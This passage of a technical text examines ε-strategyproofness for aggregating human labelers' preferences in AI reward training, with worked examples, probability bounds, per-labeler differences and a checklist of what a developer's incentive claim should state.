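A large gain can also be harmless. The lone labeler who gained 0.27 by exaggerating under majority rule helped the developer, who only wanted to serve that labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration can't worsen the welfare loss under their median rule either, because it leaves the sign of each weight unchanged, and under their assumptions the best policy depends only on the signs of the median weights. A developer who ranked rules by ε alone might therefore reject a rule that people often manipulate harmlessly and choose one where manipulation is rare but seriously harms others.

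Measuring harm requires a separate figure, such as the lowest social welfare that can result when labelers respond to their incentives. For private rules, the argument that limits the labeler's gain also shows that one report can reduce average welfare by a factor of at most $e^{\tau}$, provided rewards aren't negative. At τ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, one misreport lowers average welfare by at most about 0.095. This doesn't limit the damage when hundreds of people lie at once, as in the earlier example with 600 exaggerating labelers.

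Coordinated lies also need a separate ε. In the earlier example with three labelers, majority voting on each feature has an ε of zero for individual lies, yet two of the labelers gained 4 each by trading votes. Balkanski and Zhu's group condition applies one ε to coalitions of every size, including all participants together. Most developers don't need a bound that broad, and many could instead state the largest group they expect to act together and give the bound for that size.

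ε measures an incentive to lie but doesn't predict behaviour. Lubin and Parkes discuss measures that may come closer to how people look for profitable lies. One is the *marginal incentive*, the rate at which a participant gains from a very small change to a truthful report, which they consider appropriate if people experiment with small adjustments. In the earlier Pessimistic Social Welfare example, the marginal incentive is zero even though a large enough lie pays. Raters who adjust their answers little by little would therefore stay honest, but raters who read about the rule online might still lie.

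A low ε also does not make the answers accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues describe answers that have no settled preference behind them, and note that these are common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment.

### What a labeler knows

ε-strategyproofness protects against a labeler who knows everyone else's report and happens to be in the situation where lying pays best. Lubin and Parkes organize weaker measures along two dimensions. One is how much the participant knows about the others. The other is whether the designer considers the worst case, averages over an assumed distribution of preferences, or takes the worst distribution under which everyone's preferences are independent and identically distributed.

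The differences can be large. Jan, who wants a caution setting of 6, faces two colleagues under the rule that takes the mean of the three reports. Suppose the colleagues' reports are either the ones that reward lying most or two independent draws, uniform between 0 and 10:

| The colleagues' reports | What Jan knows | Jan's gain from the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (both 9) | Both reports | 2.00 |
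| Random | Both reports | 0.95 on average |
| Random | Only the distribution | 0.12 on average |

In the last case, Jan has to choose a single report without seeing the others, and the best one is 8. Reporting 8 helps Jan when the colleagues' reports are low and hurts when they are high, so most of the advantage disappears.

*Strategyproofness in the Large*, by Azevedo and Budish, proposes a criterion for situations with many participants who know little about each other. Once the population is large enough, truth-telling must be within ε of optimal on average over the others' reports. This must hold whenever those reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every report some chance. Participants take as given the rule's "prices", which may be actual prices or other summary statistics that no single report noticeably changes. In preference training, the closest thing to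 a price is the fitted reward, which one rater among a million can reasonably treat as fixed but one department among four can't.

Majority voting on noisy answers does well by this standard. In the earlier example, the worst-case gain was 0.27 for any number of labelers, but the average gain was 0.021 with a hundred other labelers and 0.002 with ten thousand.

Some rules fail however large the population is. Suppose a company trains a personal version of an assistant for each employee on that employee's answers alone, with the usual penalty. Each employee can then gain by exaggerating to offset the penalty, as the lone labeler did earlier, and the gain is the same whether the company has ten employees or a million.

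Schummer criticizes definitions that permit a small chance of a large gain. These definitions depend on participants having the beliefs the designer expects and no better information. In the vote with a hundred others, the average gain of 0.021 is an 8% chance of gaining 0.27. A labeler who sees the running totals on a dashboard knows whether the 0.27 gain is available. The assumption that raters are independent can also fail, for instance when a news story moves thousands of them in the same direction. For anonymous raters on separate contracts, truthfulness in large populations seems a sensible standard. With a few departments, or with labelers who can see each other's answers, the developer needs the worst-case figure.

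### When the bound holds only with high probability

Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound for their median rule holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. As they state it, the labeler's gain is at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of answers from each, and $\kappa_i$ a coefficient that is larger when labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

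Taken literally, the statement leaves nothing random for the probability to describe, because it fixes the other labelers' data and averages over labeler $i$'s own answers. In the proof, the probability concerns how representative the labeler's truthful answers are. They usually lead to an estimate close to the labeler's true parameter, and then the labeler loses at most the bound by being honest. With probability up to δ, they are so unrepresentative that the estimate is further off, and the bound doesn't apply.

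The definition of ε-strategyproofness concerns the average gain, so a developer has to include the bad cases. If $b$ is the bound and $R$ the range of the labeler's utility, then

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,b+\delta R \;\le\; b+\delta R.$$

With δ = 0.05 and a range of 10, the bad cases can add as much as 0.5 to ε. A developer who reported $b = 0.1$ as ε would have proved only that ε is at most about 0.6.

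δ enters the bound only through a logarithm. With ten features and 100 labelers, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises $b$ by 16% and cuts the additional term from 0.5 to 0.001. The developer has to choose δ before training because the algorithm uses it to set the margin for estimation error.

The "constant" in the bound hides a larger problem. It includes a factor of

$$2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature vector and $B$ that of a true reward parameter. Rewards then lie between $-LB$ and $LB$. For a range of 1 the factor is about 4.3, and for a range of 10 it is about 150. The reason is that a labeler with very strong preferences gives nearly the same answer every time, which reveals little about how strong they are.

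This example sets $\kappa_i$ and the remaining constant to 1 and keeps ten features, 100 labelers and δ = 0.0001. Bringing the bound down to a tenth of the range takes about 43,000 answers from each labeler if the range is 1, and about 540,000 if the range is 10. The true ε may be far smaller than this bound, but a developer can learn from a rate such as $\sqrt{d/n}$ only how the bound shrinks as data accumulate, not whether it is small for the data at hand.

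Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, put the probability into the definition. They study laboratory experiments in which a subject's answers determine later questions. At the end, the experimenter gives the subject whichever option they chose in the last question, so a subject may lie early on to be offered better options later. Their method is $(\tau,\nu)$-incentive compatible if, in every sufficiently long experiment, the probability that a strategic subject gains more than $\tau$ over a truthful one is at most $\nu$. Here $\tau$ is an amount of utility, not a privacy level, and Echenique and Prasad use ε for the error in the learned preferences.

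The same conversion applies, so the average gain is at most $\tau+\nu R$. With ν = 0.01 and payoffs of up to \$1,000, $\nu R$ alone is \$10.

Conversely, a rule can fail the two-part condition even when no lie helps. The condition compares a truthful run with an independent strategic run, so it counts differences in luck as gains. Suppose a rule ignores the answers and tosses a fair coin between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0. In a quarter of pairs of runs, the strategic subject gets 1 and the truthful subject gets 0. The rule therefore fails the condition for any τ below 1 and ν below 0.25, even though it is exactly strategyproof on average. A developer who uses this definition should compare the average rewards of the trained policies instead of single replies, so that randomness in the model's output doesn't count as manipulation.

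Keeping the two numbers separate is useful because a single ε can hide a 1% chance of a large loss from honesty. A risk-averse labeler may care about that chance more than the average loss suggests.

Echenique and Prasad also show that keeping the gain small need not require huge amounts of data. For subjects who state their beliefs about $n$ possible events, their method needs a number of questions that grows with $\log(1/\tau)$, so going from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.001 at most triples the leading term. Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound, the same hundredfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many answers. But a developer with a fixed list of comparisons and noisy raters lacks the advantages of Echenique and Prasad's setting, where the experimenter can choose each question based on previous answers and pay for the last one, and truthful subjects never answer at random.

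### A different ε for each labeler

The coefficient $\kappa_i$ differs between labelers, so the bound does too. Suppose the features are caution and brevity, and the available policies can set the average of each anywhere from 0 to 1. One labeler's comparisons vary both features independently by a full unit, which gives $\kappa_i = 1.4$. Another labeler's comparisons vary brevity by only a tenth as much, which gives $\kappa_i = 10$. The second labeler's bound is about seven times as large, and that labeler would need to give about 50 times as many answers to match the first labeler's bound.

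A claim that holds for every labeler has to use the largest of these bounds. An average would hide the people with the least informative data, such as speakers of a less common language who see comparisons on only a few subjects. The bound is only an upper limit, so these people don't necessarily have the most to gain by lying. But labelers who answer honestly give up whatever they could have gained by lying, so members of a group with a larger ε may give up more than others do. Lubin and Parkes report that officials who assigned pupils to schools valued strategyproof rules because they thought it fair to remove the need for gaming, and unequal values of ε bring back some of the unfairness that those rules remove.

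A developer who assumes the other labelers are truthful can use a smaller coefficient. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that truth-telling is then approximately an equilibrium, and that the bound depends only on how well the labeler's data cover the policy that truthful reports would produce. If that policy is fully cautious and not at all brief, the second labeler's coefficient drops from 10 to 1. This guarantee is weaker because it no longer holds when others lie.

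### What a claim should state

The table lists what a developer should report alongside ε. Its example uses the previous section's privacy bound for averaged rewards, with 1,000 labelers, a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ and rewards that the developer clips to the range 0 to 1.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The value of ε and its unit | 0.02 in average reward per reply |
| The range of utilities, and whether it is common to all labelers | 0 to 1 for everyone, so ε is 2% of the range |
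| Whether ε is a proven bound or an estimate from a search | Proven bound |
| The misreports it covers | Any set of answers, including ones that no reward parameter would make likely |
| What it assumes about the other labelers | Nothing |
| Any probability of failure, and the resulting addition to ε | None |
| Differences between labelers | Same bound for all |
| The bound for groups or multiple accounts | 0.06 for three labelers or accounts |
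| The possible harm to others | One misreport lowers average welfare by at most 0.02, with no useful limit if hundreds of labelers lie |
| What it assumes about training | Training finds the best policy; an error of 0.1 in log-probabilities raises ε to 0.25 |
| The number of replies and who might care about them | At a billion replies, a gain of 0.02 could mean 20 million changed replies |
| Why labelers won't lie for a gain of this size | Unclear, since exaggerating costs a labeler nothing |
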